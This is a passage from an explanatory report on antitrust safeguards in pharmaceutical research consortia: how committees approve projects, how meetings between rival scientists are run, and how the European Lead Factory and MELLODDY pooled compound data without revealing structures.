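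Only companies have seats on the board, so everyone who votes there has a commercial stake. The law firm that runs the consortium's office and oversees antitrust compliance is the closest to an outsider, but it works for the consortium. The published structure has no special procedure for a member with a rival product, although companies can choose whether to volunteer their scientists.

This arrangement is quick, and it suits routine comparisons of laboratory methods. But the board can't check so many groups closely. If it spent ten minutes on each of 90 groups, the annual review would take 15 hours. A group could also go outside its charter months before the review, so the leadership groups and lawyers have to catch most problems.

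### Members judging their own case

All these designs let companies influence decisions that affect them. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a trend towards treating the limits of precompetitive work as "an industry choice rather than an objective standard". If the industry chooses the limits, a committee member can call a project competitive or precompetitive to suit their employer, and it is hard to prove them wrong.

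Suppose a committee is considering a joint project to find a blood test for early kidney damage. Company A already has a good test, which it has kept secret and never tried to patent. The test lets A drop dangerous compounds sooner than its rivals can, so A would rather the project didn't go ahead. If A's scientist on the committee says that the area is competitive, the other members will guess that A has relevant work of its own. Criticising the study design is safer, and the other members can't tell whether the criticism is sincere.

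The Biomarkers Consortium's patent disclosure rule would not necessarily expose the conflict, because A has no patent or application to disclose. One solution would be to let A explain its objection privately to the consortium's antitrust counsel, who could advise the committee without revealing the reason. At the July 2010 workshop, Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly, another member of the executive committee, similarly suggested that a neutral third party might have to decide which materials to share.

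The opposite problem arises when every company on the committee wants a project that would hurt someone outside it. A small firm that sells kidney tests might lose most of its business to a free test. The free test could still be better for patients, but no one on the committee has much reason to ask what would happen to the small firm's research.

Defenders of these committees can point to their members from NIH and the FDA, who have no drugs to sell and know enough science to recognise when a proposal mainly serves one company. The agencies also propose projects. In 2010 the FDA asked the Biomarkers Consortium to find better ways to measure whether antibiotics were working in trials for pneumonia and skin infections, and two years later it asked for similar work on pneumonia caught in hospital. More than 15 companies took part. Regulators later approved eight antibiotics, or expanded their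 uses, based on trials that followed the consortium's recommendations.

However, health agencies have their own reasons to favour collaboration. In *Critical Biomarkers Emerging From 'Not-So-Sexy' Science* (Borfitz, 2019), Menetski, who led the consortium, said that the FDA makes better decisions when five companies bring it the same biomarker instead of five different ones. This helps the regulator, but it also means fewer independent approaches, which worries competition lawyers. The 2010 executive committee had nobody from the FTC or the Justice Department. Agency seats are therefore a better safeguard against one company capturing a project than against a project that suits all the companies but harms competition.

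Publishing results is a similar check, because outsiders see the same findings as members and a biased comparison is harder to hide. But publication comes after the committee has chosen the project, and it can't reveal what Company A persuaded the committee not to study.

For a strategic review, the consortium's leaders interviewed more than 30 people and received 121 survey responses. Participants complained that they didn't know what was in scope, that proposals took too long, and that the roles of the two levels of committee were confusing. In response, the consortium adopted a scope based on BEST, an FDA and NIH reference work on biomarkers and other drug development tools. The new scope makes it clearer which tools qualify, but not which projects are too competitive.

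The consortium also decided to involve possible funders while a team is still writing its plan. This should keep teams from spending months on plans nobody will fund, but it gives companies more influence over the details before the executive committee votes. The consortium planned for the executive committee to discuss projects earlier too, which should help the agencies keep up.

### Refusals leave little trace

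The public record mostly covers successes. For the consortium's 20th anniversary, the NIH Record reported 35 validated methods, materials or measures and support for 10 FDA guidance documents. Menetski and colleagues list 30 approved projects but no rejected ones, and the other three bodies don't appear to publish their rejections either.

Some projects seem to have disappeared. *Partnership Examples* mentions approved concepts on lupus and depression, but neither is on Menetski and colleagues' later list. Wholley counted 15 launched or approved projects in February 2010, but that list has only ten with approval dates up to the end of that year. The consortium may have merged some projects or approved them again later, and others may have failed to find funding.

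The scope changes the consortium has described were for scientific reasons. Its project on sarcopenia, the loss of muscle in old age, first analysed data on about 26,000 older people. In 2016 FNIH refocused it on people who already had trouble moving, because they were the most likely to need treatment. Menetski and colleagues give no example of a committee refusing or narrowing a project because it was too competitive.

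This silence could mean that members know the rules and don't propose such projects, or that the committees approve them. A consortium could help outsiders find out by publishing the number of proposals it turns down each year, with a short, anonymous reason for each. A reason such as "would have required data on unapproved drugs" would show where the boundary was without revealing whose drugs they were.

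## Running meetings among rivals

Once a committee approves a project, scientists from competing companies have to meet to run it. The scope clause specifies what they should leave out, but consortia also need rules for the meetings themselves, because a conversation about shipping samples can easily turn into one about whose drug is behind schedule.

The most detailed public rules for meetings come from trade associations, which represent drug companies to governments and mostly discuss policy. Two examples are Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings*, in force since 2015, and ABPI's *Competition law rules and procedures*, which the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry last reviewed in July 2026. Research consortia publish much less. FNIH tells anyone proposing a project to the Biomarkers Consortium to review its antitrust, confidentiality and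 conflict-of-interest policies, and iSAEC also has an antitrust policy. But the Biomarkers Consortium, iSAEC, C-Path, TransCelerate, the Pistoia Alliance and the IQ Consortium do not appear to publish step-by-step procedures for meetings.

Sanofi's instructions to its staff, *Collective initiatives among competitors* (2024), apply to consortia as well as trade associations and cover research information that the associations' lists barely mention.

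### Before the discussion starts

Both associations require organisers to circulate a written agenda in advance. An ABPI member who is worried about an item can take it to the association's Legal Director before anyone discusses it. Sanofi tells its employees not to attend a meeting that has no agenda, and to leave a record of their refusal, for instance by declining the invitation. It also tells them to report any suspicious item, such as "forward strategy discussion", to its lawyers and to ask the organisers to explain it.

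In a research meeting, "company updates" would be a dangerous agenda item because it prompts each scientist to describe their own programme. "Number of samples received so far" is much safer. IEEE-ISTO's *ISTO Antitrust Guidelines* (2016), written for an organisation that hosts technical consortia outside the drug industry, add the useful step of having members approve the agenda at the start of the meeting and then follow it.

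Sanofi employees must also check the consortium itself before their first meeting. They use a questionnaire that covers whether anyone has reviewed the group's purpose under competition law and whether it has written rules for meetings. If either answer is no, they contact the company's lawyers, who can ask the consortium for safeguards or end Sanofi's participation. A consortium that neglects these precautions could therefore lose members even if no competition authority examined it.

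When a meeting opens, Innovative Medicines Canada hands out its rules and has someone read a competition statement aloud. The statement is under 200 words and makes participants responsible for any contacts outside the formal meeting. It doesn't name any topics to avoid, and people who hear it every month will probably stop listening. A research group could add a sentence about the day's main risk, such as "Please don't explain a delivery date by talking about your trials."

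Someone also has to monitor the discussion. ABPI assigns a representative to every meeting to take responsibility for compliance. Innovative Medicines Canada normally sends one too, but lets the chair do the job if nobody can come. A separate monitor is better, because the chair is trying to finish the agenda and may work for one of the companies.

### What the lists ban

ABPI members may never use its meetings to fix prices, limit supply, divide a market, organise a boycott or coordinate bids. They need the Legal Director's advice before exchanging other information, including an individual company's costs, production or future plans, and anything else companies would generally regard as confidential. The rule applies to surveys as well as conversation.

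A research consortium couldn't adopt that last category unchanged. Unpublished laboratory results are usually confidential, so its scientists would need legal advice before nearly every useful exchange. Instead, its lawyers have to approve whole types of information in advance, through the scope clause and the project plan, and leave only unexpected questions for the meeting.

Sanofi's list is closer to what drug researchers know. It includes research programmes, plans for clinical trials, launch sequences and non-public safety information. A safety consortium exists partly to share non-public safety information, so it needs an approved way to do so that doesn't depend on what people say in a meeting. Sanofi's antitrust department reviews research collaborations separately.

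Sanofi tells its staff that information is sensitive only if it is confidential, strategic, precise, about an identifiable company or product, and current or about the future. It says information must be at least six months old to count as historical, and tells employees to check local rules. Six months may be long enough for some sales figures to lose their sensitivity, but not for a decision to abandon a drug.

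Some joint projects publish what their members may not do. MSD, Novartis, Pfizer and Sanofi helped pay for the research in *Estimated glomerular filtration rate predicts incident stroke among Ghanaians with diabetes and hypertension*. They committed not to discuss prices or marketing strategy for products related to the project, and not to make any decision about a company's presence in, or withdrawal from, a therapeutic area. Research consortia should copy the second promise, because companies that learn together how difficult a disease is may be tempted to agree on which of them will keep working on it.

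### Stopping a conversation

Innovative Medicines Canada requires participants to stop discussing a topic immediately if it is banned, or if any participant is unsure whether it is. The discussion can't resume until someone has consulted a lawyer. If the group may already have discussed a banned topic, someone must promptly report the incident to the association's counsel.

At ABPI meetings, the chair decides whether to suspend a discussion, and the ABPI representative or any worried participant can ask the chair to do so. IEEE-ISTO makes its staff, officers and group chairs responsible for stopping a discussion and, if necessary, the whole meeting.

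The Canadian rule is the best of these for a research group, because a junior scientist doesn't have to win an argument with a senior chair. Someone could abuse it to stall a project they dislike, but the group can still carry on with the rest of the agenda.

If the conversation continues after a request to stop, participants should leave. *Competition law guidelines for associations* (2011), from the Swiss trade association scienceindustries, requires this and says the minute-taker must record both the request and the departure. Sanofi admits that walking out is one of the hardest things it asks of employees, and suggests beginning politely with "I don't think we should be discussing this topic". Staying silent is risky because merely listening can be an infringement under EU law.

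### A scientist mentions a stopped trial

Suppose the six companies in the invented liver project are on a monthly call, discussing when each will send its stored samples to the data manager. Companies C and D have been testing drugs against the same target. A scientist from Company C says her samples will arrive early because the firm stopped its phase 2 trial last week and her laboratory has time to spare.

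The remark meets all five of Sanofi's conditions unless Company C has announced the decision. The scientist may think the news is already public, but the others shouldn't ask for details to find out.

The chair should interrupt before anyone responds. Most scientists would want to know why the trial stopped, but nobody should ask. If the answer were "liver damage", Company D would learn much more than it had from the original remark. The chair should suspend the item, call the consortium's lawyer and move on to something unrelated.

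The scientist from Company C should stop talking and call her company's lawyer that day. She shouldn't rely on asking everyone to keep the news secret, because Company D would still know it. Company C could limit the problem by announcing the decision as soon as it is ready. If it stopped the trial because patients were in danger, it must tell regulators and the trial's doctors through the usual channels, whatever happens on the call.

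The scientist from Company D has done nothing wrong, but his position is the most awkward. He should object aloud, ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes, and leave if the discussion continues. Afterwards he should tell his company's lawyer but nobody on its competing programme, and stay out of decisions about that programme until the news is public or the lawyer clears him. If Company D had already decided to speed up or delay its own trial, the lawyer should keep the dated documents that prove it.

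**The other participants** should object too, even if they know of no competing drug at their own companies, because a large firm could easily have one they haven't heard of.

The consortium's lawyer should find out exactly what people heard, decide when the group can return to the item, and tell everyone on the call in writing not to use or repeat the information.

The minutes could read:

> At 10:20, during item 3, the participant from Company C mentioned a matter outside the agenda. The chair stopped the discussion at once. The participant from Company D objected. Nobody discussed the matter further. The chair called counsel at 10:25 and postponed item 3. The meeting continued with item 4 at 10:40.

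The minutes shouldn't repeat the remark, because they also go to companies that missed the call. But if they recorded only that "a discussion took place", Company D couldn't use them to show that it had objected. The lawyer can keep the exact words in a separate, restricted note.

An automatic note-taker would make this harder because it would record the remark and might send it to everyone. Sanofi warns that competition authorities can seize AI-generated minutes along with laptops and private messages. Deleting the file could look like destroying evidence, so the lawyer should keep the original and limit access to it. It would have been better to decide before the call whether to allow the software.

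Each participant should check the draft minutes a few days after the meeting. ABPI requires both the group and ABPI's representative to approve them. Sanofi tells employees to formally request a correction if the minutes are inaccurate or don't record that someone left.

The consortium should also change the agenda item, because asking people for delivery dates in front of their rivals encourages them to explain those dates. Each company can instead send its date privately to the data manager, who tells the group only the date testing can begin.

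### Three ways to use a lawyer

iSAEC involves its lawyer in every board meeting. A lawyer who hears the remark about the trial can respond within seconds, and nobody has to decide whether it is serious enough to justify a phone call. But the arrangement covers only the board. Scientists in smaller groups are more likely to discuss particular drugs in detail.

The IQ Consortium relies on Faegre Drinker, the law firm that runs its office. Lawyers who handle a consortium's administration can notice a worrying project before a scientist asks about it. More than 1,700 scientists took part in the consortium's work in 2020, according to BioPharm International, though the consortium itself gives a figure of about 1,200. Lawyers can't easily attend every meeting of a group that size. If 90 working groups each met for an hour a month, sending a lawyer to every meeting would take 1,080 hours a year.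 At an assumed $700 an hour, that would cost $756,000, or about $19,000 for each of 40 companies.

Large drug companies could afford to send lawyers to these meetings, but they would have more trouble finding enough lawyers who can follow the science. Some scientists would also say less with a lawyer listening.

The cheapest option is to keep a lawyer on call. This suits a small group with a narrow task, but it fails if nobody recognises a legal problem. For example, a scientist who thinks competition law is only about prices won't ask the lawyer about a stopped trial.

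Early on, TransCelerate had only two full-time employees and outsourced its legal work, auditing and IT, according to *Mission TransCelerate* (Wright, 2014). Two of its leaders, Lee and Chang (2026), write in *How To Lead A Moonshot Collaboration* that strong legal guidance from the outset made people more candid, because they knew what they could safely discuss. Lee and Chang have an interest in praising their own organisation, but their explanation is plausible, since careful people who don't know where the limit is will tend to avoid even some topics that are allowed.

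According to the same article, TransCelerate deliberately made time for tea breaks, early arrivals and conversations in the parking lot, so that people could try out half-formed ideas on a few others first. Lee and Chang consider this informal time as important as the formal sessions. The practice would worry many competition lawyers, and ABPI specifically warns members that competition law covers conversations over coffee and on the way to meetings.

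Wright also quotes TransCelerate's first chief executive, Dalvir Gill, on a "side benefit" of the committee meetings that senior people from the member companies held every two weeks. Gill said they got to know one another, which made it far easier to collaborate outside TransCelerate. Such collaborations may have been proper, but TransCelerate's rules and lawyers would not necessarily have covered them.

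None of the three arrangements deals well with informal contact. Banning tea breaks would be silly, and the group would lose some of its best ideas. A consortium can instead have one of its staff join the breaks, and can ask people to bring any idea they tried out there back to the full meeting. Participants can also formally distance themselves from an informal conversation afterwards, as Sanofi tells its employees.

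A sensible compromise for a large consortium would be to have a lawyer at board meetings, the first meeting of each project, and any meeting where members compare results from their own drugs. A trained monitor could cover the rest, with a lawyer available by phone.

### Who should run the meeting, and who should stay out

Contreras and Vertinsky recommend that a consortium's leaders and lawyer be independent of every member. A lawyer employed by one member would have divided loyalties after hearing about a rival's trial, and the rival's scientist would hesitate to confide in that lawyer. A chair employed by one member would have a reason to delay interrupting a rival's scientist who was revealing too much.

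They also want a balanced board, so that no faction can control the votes. They cite a 1988 Supreme Court case against a company that had packed a standards group with voters who shared its interest in restraining competition.

iSAEC, like the SNP Consortium before it, has an independent chairman and chief executive. C-Path calls itself a "neutral convener". The Biomarkers Consortium has its own staff within FNIH, outside both government and industry. Knight, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Mittleman (2015), in *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations*, interviewed 36 of its senior leaders and concluded that these staff were crucial to keeping projects moving. They also found that each founding member could veto any project, though none had ever done so.

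TransCelerate gave its members a much larger role. In 2014 its chairman was Johnson & Johnson's chief scientific officer, and Gill worked from an office in a GSK building. Gill argued that consortia often fail because outside consultants run them and the companies never get deeply involved. Senior executives can commit staff and make sure their companies use the results, but they also know the most about their companies' plans. TransCelerate pairs project leaders from different companies to prevent bias. The pairing stops one firm from dominating a project, but the two leaders can still learn too much about each other's business.

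Contreras and Vertinsky advise keeping staff on competing programmes out of the shared research. Someone who works on a rival drug can't forget a stray remark, and might act on it without meaning to. For the liver project, a company could send a toxicologist from its central laboratory instead of the doctor who designs its liver drug trials. The advice raises a similar problem for a small company, which may have only one suitable expert and would then have to choose between the consortium and its own drug.

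Consortium scientists can't be completely separated from their own organisations, because they need advice from colleagues. In the Biomarkers Consortium's early days, team members from the FDA and industry asked whether they could consult their organisations about a project. The executive committee quickly wrote a new confidentiality agreement that allowed it, according to Knight and colleagues. A consortium that permits this should have each member list the colleagues its scientists may consult, and leave out anyone who works on a competing drug.

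### Do the rules change behaviour?

Nobody seems to have tested whether these procedures reduce improper exchanges. This would be hard to study because people hide the worst exchanges and may never notice the accidental ones. Consortia with strict rules may also attract companies that were already careful.

People who run collaborations think that rules and training help. *To Antipolis, my sisters!*, a study of the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, quotes ETSI's view that "competition cases could have been avoided if people had been educated". ETSI set up a compliance programme from 1997. It knew its own cases, so its view deserves some weight, but it had no comparison group.

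Companies may well ignore rules about private conversations with rivals if they often ignore a ban that outsiders can check. US law bans people from serving as directors of competing companies, and anyone can look up who sits on a public company's board. Manjunath, Kahrobai and colleagues (2024), in *Illegal interlocks among life science company boards of directors*, examined 2,241 public companies and found that 10–20% of board members held such overlapping seats at any given time. The number of overlaps had more than doubled in two decades. The comparison isn't exact, because a consortium's monitor can object on the spot and nobody does that when a company appoints a director.

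Formal meetings can also give people a chance to talk privately. In the US litigation over generic drug prices, the allegations include contacts between competitors at industry meetings, according to a panel in Concurrences' *Antitrust in Life Science* (2022). An agenda and an opening statement would do little to stop people who came to fix prices, but they are more likely to help a scientist who hadn't realised that a stopped trial was a sensitive subject.

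The rules more certainly benefit a company that behaves well, because the minutes give it evidence that it objected. Consortia could learn more about how the rules affect behaviour by counting how often someone stops a discussion or calls the lawyer. If 90 working groups held a thousand meetings in a year and nobody called the lawyer, the consortium should suspect that its members weren't recognising problems.

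## Pooling compound libraries without revealing them

Meeting rules can stop a scientist from describing a molecule, but they don't help companies that want to test one another's molecules. Each large drug company keeps a library of compounds that it has made or bought over decades, and most scope clauses exclude these libraries. But in 2013 seven companies began letting competitors test part of their libraries through a partnership called the European Lead Factory (ELF). Later, ten companies trained a shared computer model on their chemical data without showing the data to one another.

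ELF was possible because a laboratory can test a compound without knowing what it is. In high-throughput screening, robots put a tiny amount of each compound into its own well on a plastic plate, add the target protein and measure whether the protein behaves differently. The laboratory needs only a code number for each well. Chemists need the structures later, and only for the hits, the compounds that worked, which they try to improve. A consortium can therefore keep hundreds of thousands of structures hidden and reveal a few dozen.

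### Do companies own different compounds?

Companies would gain little from pooling libraries that contained the same molecules. *Big pharma screening collections* (2013) compared the collections of AstraZeneca and Bayer. It represented each molecule by a "fingerprint", a list of its structural features, and looked for the closest matches in the other company's collection. The two collections had few molecules in common and few that were similar.

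Chemists often measure this similarity with the Tanimoto score. If one molecule has $a$ features, another has $b$, and they share $c$, the score is

$$T=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

Two molecules with 40 and 50 features that share 30 of them score 30/60, or 0.5. Molecules with identical fingerprints score 1.

Besnard, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Joint European Compound Library*, found the same pattern among about 321,000 compounds that the seven companies gave to ELF. Each company's compounds covered a different area of chemistry. ELF had asked for compounds that were unique and not on sale, which makes the result less striking. The AstraZeneca and Bayer comparison is better evidence about whole collections, though it covers only two companies. The 2015 paper also describes a way to make such comparisons without disclosing structures, so companies can first check whether a pool is worthwhile.

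Two firms can also exchange compounds directly. In 2015 AstraZeneca and Sanofi, both members of ELF, agreed to exchange 210,000 compounds each. Neither paid the other or restricted how the other could use the compounds, according to Fortune (2015). They chose compounds that differed from what the other already had. Unlike in ELF, they also shared the structures and the instructions for making the compounds, according to Chemistry World's *AstraZeneca and Sanofi aim to facilitate drug discovery*.

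BioCentury's *Compound collaborations* explains the swap as a decision to profit from later work on the hits instead of from owning the starting compounds. A swap is also easier to judge than a pool because each side gives and gets the same number of compounds and has only one partner to trust. But neither side can take its structures back if the relationship breaks down. In ELF, a company would have had to trust six competitors and an unknown number of outsiders.

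### What the members put in and got back

ELF's founding companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Janssen, Lundbeck, Merck Serono, Sanofi and UCB, and they had 23 partners from universities and small firms. According to European Lead Factory (2019), the first phase ran from January 2013 to May 2018 on a budget of €196 million. The Innovative Medicines Initiative paid €80 million, and the rest came as in-kind contributions of €91 million from the companies and €25 million from the public partners.

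The companies initially supplied 326,350 compounds. Chemists at universities and small firms then designed and made the rest, bringing the total to 500,095, according to European Lead Factory's *Joint European Compound Library >500 000 compounds*. In return, each company could screen the whole library against a limited number of its own targets, at its own site. It could use these screens to revive a project for which its own collection had not produced good hits.

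Researchers at any European university or small firm could also propose a target, and ELF would screen it for free at a separate European Screening Centre. A committee judged the proposals on their science, novelty and whether a robot could run the test. The partners expected many more proposals than they received, and Laverty, Orrling and colleagues (2015) admit to "a certain naivety" about this in *The European lead factory*. Many academic tests weren't reliable enough for a robot, and the long legal agreements put academics off. ELF eventually received 157 full proposals and accepted 88.

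### Who sees what at each step

ELF used an honest broker, a neutral party that holds members' confidential data and releases only what the rules allow. The broker was mostly software, but a few administrators from outside the screening projects set up and audited each one (Paillard, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016, *The ELF Honest Data Broker*).

Suppose a university group proposes a protein involved in Parkinson's disease. An administrator enters the protein's standard identification number, and the software compares it with every existing project. ELF would screen a target only once for a given effect, such as blocking it, because it promised each proposer exclusive rights to the hits and a second project would have received only the remaining ones. A company that owned compounds in the library could also withhold them from screening against a particular target, to avoid helping a rival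 project.

The laboratory then tests the entire library. The project team, which includes the university group, can see how strongly each compound acted, calculated properties such as its size, and which compounds resemble one another, but not their structures or who supplied them. The team can order up to 1% of the library for further tests, and must then cut the list to no more than 0.1%, or about 350 compounds.

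At this point only a clearance team sees the structures. The team is a small group of ELF chemists for a university's project, or an expert appointed by the company for a company's project. It picks up to 55 compounds, and the software sends each one to its owner for a final check that releasing it won't interfere with the owner's rights or plans. The owner isn't told what the target is or who proposed it. Up to 50 compounds then go to the proposer, who only then learns their structures and where they came from.

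| Stage | Compounds left | Who newly sees structures | Does the compound's owner know the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | More than 300,000 | Nobody | No, unless it has blocked that target |
| Further tests | Up to 1% | Nobody | No |
| Preliminary list | Up to 0.1% | Clearance team | No |
| Owner's check | Up to 55 | Nobody (owners already know their own) | No |
| Released hits | Up to 50 | Proposer | Not from the check |

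Nobody can reverse a selection, because a clearance team could then look at 350 structures, put them back and ask for another 350 until it had seen the whole library.

Project teams could upload known molecules and search for similar ones, which is a normal way to sort hits. But a company could also have uploaded thousands of structures and looked for similarity scores of exactly 1, to find out which of them its competitors already had. Paillard and colleagues call this "fishing". To prevent it, the software reports each score only as a range 0.1 wide. Two molecules with 60 features each that share 58 score about 0.94, so they fall into the same top range as identical ones. The team learns that the library contains something close, which is enough for sorting hits, but not whether it contains the exact molecule.

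### Who owns a hit

The proposer kept control of the target and gained exclusive rights to the released compounds. ELF removed those compounds from the library so nobody else would find them. ELF would publish the results of public projects after three years. Proposers could publish earlier, but the partners could delay a paper while someone applied for a patent, and could refuse publication only on a few defined grounds.

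The companies kept ownership of whatever they contributed. They and the designers of new compounds could earn payments when a project reached agreed milestones. Halfway through the first phase, ELF waived later payments for work on neglected tropical diseases because charities could not afford them. Laverty and colleagues say the reward scheme was so complicated that it discouraged some outsiders from taking part.

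If a university or small firm wanted a commercial partner, it had to approach ELF's member companies first, though it could turn their offers down. *The European Lead Factory* (Karawajczyk, Orrling and colleagues, 2017) counts this as a benefit to the companies because it showed them new targets they would not otherwise have known about. The deal was reasonable for a proposer who had just received a very expensive screen free of charge. But it also gave competing companies an early look at the same ideas, and the targets that the software had hidden were revealed when a proposer sought funding.

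### Ten years of results

In the first phase, the member companies ran 105 screens, which produced 89 lists of hits. The companies began laboratory work on 29 of these, and three projects had reached the stage at which chemists turn a promising compound into a possible drug. Universities and small firms received 72 lists. Their work led to at least two new companies, including Keapstone Therapeutics, to which the charity Parkinson's UK committed £1.3 million. Richard Mead of the University of Sheffield, whose research the company was based on, said his group and others had screened commercial and academic libraries without finding anything useful.

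The second phase, ESCulab, had a much smaller budget of €36.5 million, according to Grünenthal, a German drug company that joined for this phase. Grünenthal and the French company Servier added about 50,000 compounds, bringing the total to roughly 535,000. ELF hoped to run up to 185 more screens. It accepted 147 projects and delivered 105 lists of hits, according to the final report on CORDIS, the European Union's research website (*European Screening Centre; Unique Library for Attractive Biology*). About a quarter of those lists (26) went to universities and small firms, compared with 45% in the first phase.

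Van Vlijmen, Pannifer and colleagues report in *The European Lead Factory* (2024) that, across both phases, ELF screened its library against about 270 targets and in 15 tests that measured effects on whole cells instead of on a chosen protein. A handful of projects had reached phase 1 clinical trials by the time ELF closed.

These are good results for early drug research, but they can't show how much pooling helped. Members wrote nearly all the accounts of ELF, and nobody screened the same targets against one company's library alone to compare the number of hits. The best evidence is indirect. In several of the first 12 hit lists, groups of related compounds included molecules from more than one company, so the pool gave chemists more related compounds to work with than any single library would have.

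ELF ended on 30 November 2023. It had planned to set up a foundation and keep sharing for at least three more years, but too few partners supported this and it couldn't find other funding. European Lead Factory's *FAQ* says several partners' priorities had changed. Two companies kept sharing for six more months to finish their last projects. The companies' willingness to share therefore depended partly on public money, even though the safeguards were already in place. They may also have had less to gain, since they had already screened many of their best targets against the library.

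### What ELF could still leak

Its software protected structures well, but not completely. An expert appointed and paid by the company could see up to 350 compounds in each project. With about 15 screens per company in the first phase, that is up to about 5,250 structures, or 1.5% of a library of 350,000. That share is small, but it consists of the compounds that worked on targets the company cares about.

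ELF also gave each member company a physical copy of the whole library to screen at its own site. Chemists can often identify a compound from a sample if they have enough of it and the right instruments. Software can't prevent this, so the companies had to trust one another not to try, though the small samples would have made identification harder.

Keeping targets secret was harder because some of ELF's rules depended on comparing them. If ELF rejected a proposal because another group had already taken the target, the proposer would learn that someone else was working on it, though not who. Owners' right to block a target could also reveal information. Paillard and colleagues don't explain whether owners reviewed each target or gave the administrators a list in advance. Owners who reviewed each target would learn what others were working on, while a list would reveal the owners' own work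 to the administrators, who would need to guard the list as closely as any structure.

The owner's final check could also reveal something about the target. If a company is asked to clear six related compounds, all of which it originally made to block one enzyme, it can make a decent guess at the target without being told. It still doesn't know who is interested, so the guess is much less useful than the coffee-break remark about a stopped trial.

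The software also let a team see how often a compound had acted on each broad class of protein across projects, which helps identify compounds that bind to many different proteins. When ELF had run only one or two projects on a class, a team could learn a lot about a single project from those counts. Price surveys have the same weakness when groups are small, and requiring a minimum number of projects would fix it.

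### Sharing what the data teach

Companies that only want to predict how molecules will behave can collaborate without moving any compounds. Kramer, Ting and colleagues (2018) combined data from three companies on how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes drugs, and on how toxic they are. They looked for pairs of molecules that differed by one small change. If replacing a hydrogen atom with a fluorine atom in a certain position usually makes a molecule last longer in the body, the companies can share that rule without showing the full molecules behind it. A rule based on many pairs reveals little about any one of them, though a rule based on a single pair might reveal quite a lot about what its owner has been making.

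In federated learning, several companies train one model together while each company's data stay on computers that it controls. The model contains many numbers, called weights, that determine its predictions. In each round of training, every company starts with the same weights, tests the model on its own molecules and calculates how to change the weights to reduce the errors. It sends those changes, but not the molecules, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines all the companies' changes, updates the model and sends it back for the next round.

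The changes can themselves reveal something about a company's data, so the coordinator shouldn't see them individually. One common solution is for each pair of companies to agree on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Say that companies A, B and C want to change a weight by 4, −1 and 3. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 5. They then send:

$$\begin{aligned}
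A&: \; 4+7+2=13\\
B&: \; -1-7+5=-3\\
C&: \; 3-2-5=-4
\end{aligned}$$

The coordinator can't tell what any of them wanted, but the total is 6, exactly as it would have been without the secret numbers.

### MELLODDY

The largest test of this idea in drug research was MELLODDY, another Innovative Medicines Initiative project, which ran from 2019 to 2022. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes the system, which ten drug companies used to train models on chemical and test data they had accumulated over decades. Universities, technology companies and start-ups helped build it.

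MELLODDY's model had two parts. All ten companies trained the first, which turned a molecule's features into a general description. Each company had its own private second part, which used that description to predict the results of the company's laboratory tests. Only changes to the shared part left a company's control, and the system combined them cryptographically, so a company didn't have to tell the others which targets it had tests for. In this respect MELLODDY protected its members better than ELF, which had to know every target to run its screens.

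Heyndrickx and colleagues published the main results in 2023. The companies' data covered more than 21 million molecules and 40,000 laboratory tests, with over 2.6 billion measurements. Every company's models improved overall, but the gains were modest, typically a few per cent. The models improved most at predicting safety and how the body handles a drug, probably because companies measure those things in similar ways for all their drugs, while one company's test on an unusual target may have no equivalent elsewhere. The models could also make reliable predictions for a wider range of molecules. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

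A gain of a few per cent is useful when a model helps to choose among thousands of molecules, and the members obtained it without revealing their compounds' structures to anyone. It would disappoint a company that had hoped for a large advantage over firms outside the project.

The project's privacy researchers also tried to attack this kind of model. The main worry was membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model to predict the behaviour of a molecule that it suspects a competitor has made. Models are often more confident about molecules they were trained on, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the molecule was in somebody's data. The secret numbers in the example above don't prevent this, because the attacker studies the finished model, not the messages used to build it.

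Krüger and colleagues showed in 2025 that drug-discovery models in general can reveal molecules they were trained on. Using only the models' outputs, they identified some of these molecules in every data set they tried. Molecules with the rarer result, such as the few active compounds in a screen, were especially easy to identify, and those are often the most valuable. Models that represented a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds seemed to leak less than other kinds.

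These attacks can only help confirm a guess, so the attacker must already have the right molecule in mind. In a ten-member project, the attacker also wouldn't learn which of the other nine companies had made the molecule, but in a two-member project it would know, since there is only one other company.

Later networks have applied the method to other problems. In 2025 AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began training OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached, on structures from their own laboratories. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them later that year, and the software company Apheris runs the system. Each structure shows both a target and a compound that binds to it, so a leak would reveal more than a leak from a list of molecules.

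Eli Lilly took a different approach the same year with TuneLab, which lets small biotechnology firms use models trained on Lilly's data. In return, the firms help train the models on their own data. Federated learning keeps each side's molecules hidden from the other, but Lilly and these firms are much less equal than MELLODDY's members were. A small firm that comes to depend on the models has no obvious replacement for them if Lilly changes the terms.

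### Secrecy is the easier half

All these methods mainly protect secrets. Competition lawyers care more about whether a company can learn its competitors' plans and whether the companies still compete.

Hiding data helps with the first of those. A member of ELF could use competitors' compounds without learning which diseases they were working on, and a member of MELLODDY could benefit from competitors' tests without knowing what they had tested. That is a better safeguard than asking scientists to keep quiet in a meeting. But a lawyer should look at the hints about targets first, even if the chemists are more worried about structures. The US Justice Department's argument in the frozen potato case is also a reason not to assume that anonymous, combined data are automatically safe.

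Software does much less to keep the companies competing than to hide their compounds' structures. For example, ELF had a rule that it would screen a target only once, to protect the value of each list of hits. If this rule applied between member companies, as Paillard and colleagues' description suggests, the first company to choose a target kept the others from using the shared library for it. They could still screen their own libraries, which was essential to competition. If members had also agreed not to work on one another's targets, they would have been dividing up research, however well the software hid the structures.

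Pooling can also put companies outside the pool at a disadvantage. ELF's library was free to universities and small firms, which is a strong point in its favour, but large companies couldn't use it unless they joined, as Grünenthal and Servier were able to do later. In a federated network, outsiders don't get the better model. That matters little when the model is a few per cent better, but could matter a great deal if the gap grew.

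If most large companies also use the same model to predict which molecules will be toxic, one error could lead them all to drop the same promising compound. MELLODDY's private second parts reduced this risk because each company still made its own predictions from its own tests. A network that gives every member an identical finished model lacks this protection, so its members would need to keep testing some of the molecules the model predicts will be toxic.

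## Moving safety data inside the boundary

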